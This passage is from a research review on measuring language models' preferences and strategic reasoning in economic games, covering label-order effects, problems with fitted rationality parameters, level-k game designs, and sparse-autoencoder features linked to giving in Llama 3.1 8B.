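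To remove the effect of order, Buchanan and Foster showed every pair twice, with the labels swapped. Suppose A scores 3 points higher than B at first, and B scores 1 point higher than A after the swap. Then the model's preference for the investment originally labelled A is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the advantage of being labelled A is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Researchers who always list the generous option first in a study of giving could mistake this label advantage for altruism.

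As a check, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if r were 0.0001 and 0.0045. Their method recovered values of 0.00009 and 0.0046, so it can measure a preference of this form when a model has one. But the scores describe only the model's immediate answer, and a model that reasons at length before answering may choose differently.

### When a parameter only summarises fit

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) show how easily an estimate can become meaningless. They corrected the first version of their study, in which they had fitted a precision parameter λ to games between seven language models and interpreted it as a measure of rationality.

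In one of the games, players receive a secret number from 1 to 6, claim to have that number or a higher one, and decide which claims to challenge. The researchers capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, usually reached this limit during its hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The program then filled in a fixed move. This happened for 1,274 of the model's 1,280 recorded moves, so the λ fitted to them described the program's behavior. The same fault produced 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all recorded as defections. Abels and colleagues avoided this problem by treating answers as missing if they were still unreadable after three more attempts.

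For the other models in the prisoner's dilemma, λ was practically zero. This would normally mean that they chose at random, but they cooperated in about 90% of their valid answers. λ was this low because the utility function counted only the model's own points. By that measure, defecting on a cooperative partner is nearly always better, so a player who keeps cooperating seems to keep choosing the worse option. Since λ cannot be negative, zero is the best fit. A function that gave some weight to the partner's points could have produced a high λ from the same moves.

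Pechon-Elkins and Chun now treat λ as a summary of how well the choices fit one particular formula. Several of its ingredients have little to do with rationality:

- **Units.** GPT-4o Mini's λ in the bluffing game was 1.11. If the game had paid ten times as many points, the same behaviour would give 0.111.
- **Temperature.** Randomness in how the model draws its tokens lowers λ in the same way as careless reasoning.
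- **Beliefs.** The formula used a fixed rule for what each model expected its opponent to do, which the researchers had chosen themselves.

None of the tested versions of quantal response equilibrium predicted new choices better than simply assuming that each language model bluffs at its own constant rate.

The prompt's wording also affected how often GPT-4o Mini bluffed. With a secret number of 3 or less, it bluffed 8% of the time when the prompt told the game as a story, and 65% to 67% of the time when the prompt described the same payoffs more formally. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time with every wording. The story also used the word "bluff" and gave an example, so what caused the difference in GPT-4o Mini is uncertain. Still, an estimate of its bluffing rate from the story prompt would have been badly wrong for the formal prompts, and vice versa.

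### What do models expect from other players?

When the prompt does not disclose the rule the partner follows, researchers also need to know what a language model believes about its partner. In 2026, Jiannan Xu and colleagues used models' moves alone to estimate what the models assumed about their opponents' reasoning.

In many games, a player's depth of reasoning can't be inferred from their move, because different depths lead to the same move, as they often did in Gill and Rosokha's experiment. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of two players dividing a pool of items. If a level-0 player claims some of the items, the level-1 reply is to claim the rest, and the level-2 reply to that is the original claim, so levels 0 and 2 can't be told apart.

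They designed four games in which each level of reasoning up to at least 9 has its own move. In one, each player asks for between 50 and 70 points and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 24 if she asked for exactly two fewer than her opponent, or 8 if she asked for exactly one fewer. A level-0 player asks for 70, so a level-1 player asks for 68 and earns 92. A level-2 player asks for 66, and so on.

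Four language models played the games under two conditions. The prompt either described how deeply the opponent reasoned or showed 30 of the opponent's earlier moves, from which the model had to infer the depth. The table shows how often the models made the best reply, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Game | Opponent's depth described | 30 earlier moves shown |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 points | 49–91% | 81–91% |
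| A similar game with five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay their bids | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Each player demands part of 20 points | 49–88% | Under 3% |

(The second column uses the opponents with the least random play.)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game when the prompt described the opponent's depth, mostly because it stopped one step too early, though its individual steps were usually correct. Models that saw earlier moves also tended to be off by only one level in the auction, but they were almost never close in the last game.

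These models can work out a good reply to a stated belief, but in some games their choices are far from the best reply to what they have observed. Assuming that players' beliefs are correct is therefore as risky with language models as with people.

Teo (2026) argues in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, that language models do not revise their beliefs at all during a game. In repeated public goods games, people's contributions fell from round to round, while those of Qwen 2.5 models stayed level or rose. The models cooperated less when the prompt gave the game a fixed length, but they did not defect in the final round. Teo takes this as a sign that they recall how people play such games without working out the consequences. An altruist would also cooperate in the last round, so the moves alone cannot distinguish altruism from recall. The study covers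 only one older family of models, and Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma.

### Looking inside a model

Examining a language model's internals can narrow down the possible explanations for its behaviour. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play the dictator game. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46% of the money on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49% when described in the prompt as "a generous decision maker" and 22% when described as selfish.

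The researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's internal activity under these two prompts. Sparse autoencoders break that activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers selected the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts, across several wordings and amounts of money.

They then kept the generous prompt but gave some of these features the values they had under the selfish prompt. Changing the features most active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a 27-point gap between the two prompts. Changing those most active in quick judgements, such as whether a sentence is positive, lowered it by 1.0 point, and changing a random set of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6 points. The reasoning features therefore have a causal effect on giving,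 although other parts of the model may matter too.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into a single adjustment that shifts the model's activity toward what the generous or the selfish prompt produces. In a trust game, the model invested 16% of its money without the adjustment, 43% with the generous version and 3% with the selfish one. Contributions to a public good changed in the same directions. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment does not simply make the model write larger numbers.

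This suggests that the same internal features influence choices in several games, even though the model's unadjusted behaviour differs between them. In the dictator game, a stronger adjustment towards generosity moved giving towards an equal split. In the ultimatum game, it raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder. An altruistic responder would be more willing to accept a low offer, since rejecting it also takes money from the proposer, so a preference for equal division explains both results better than altruism does.
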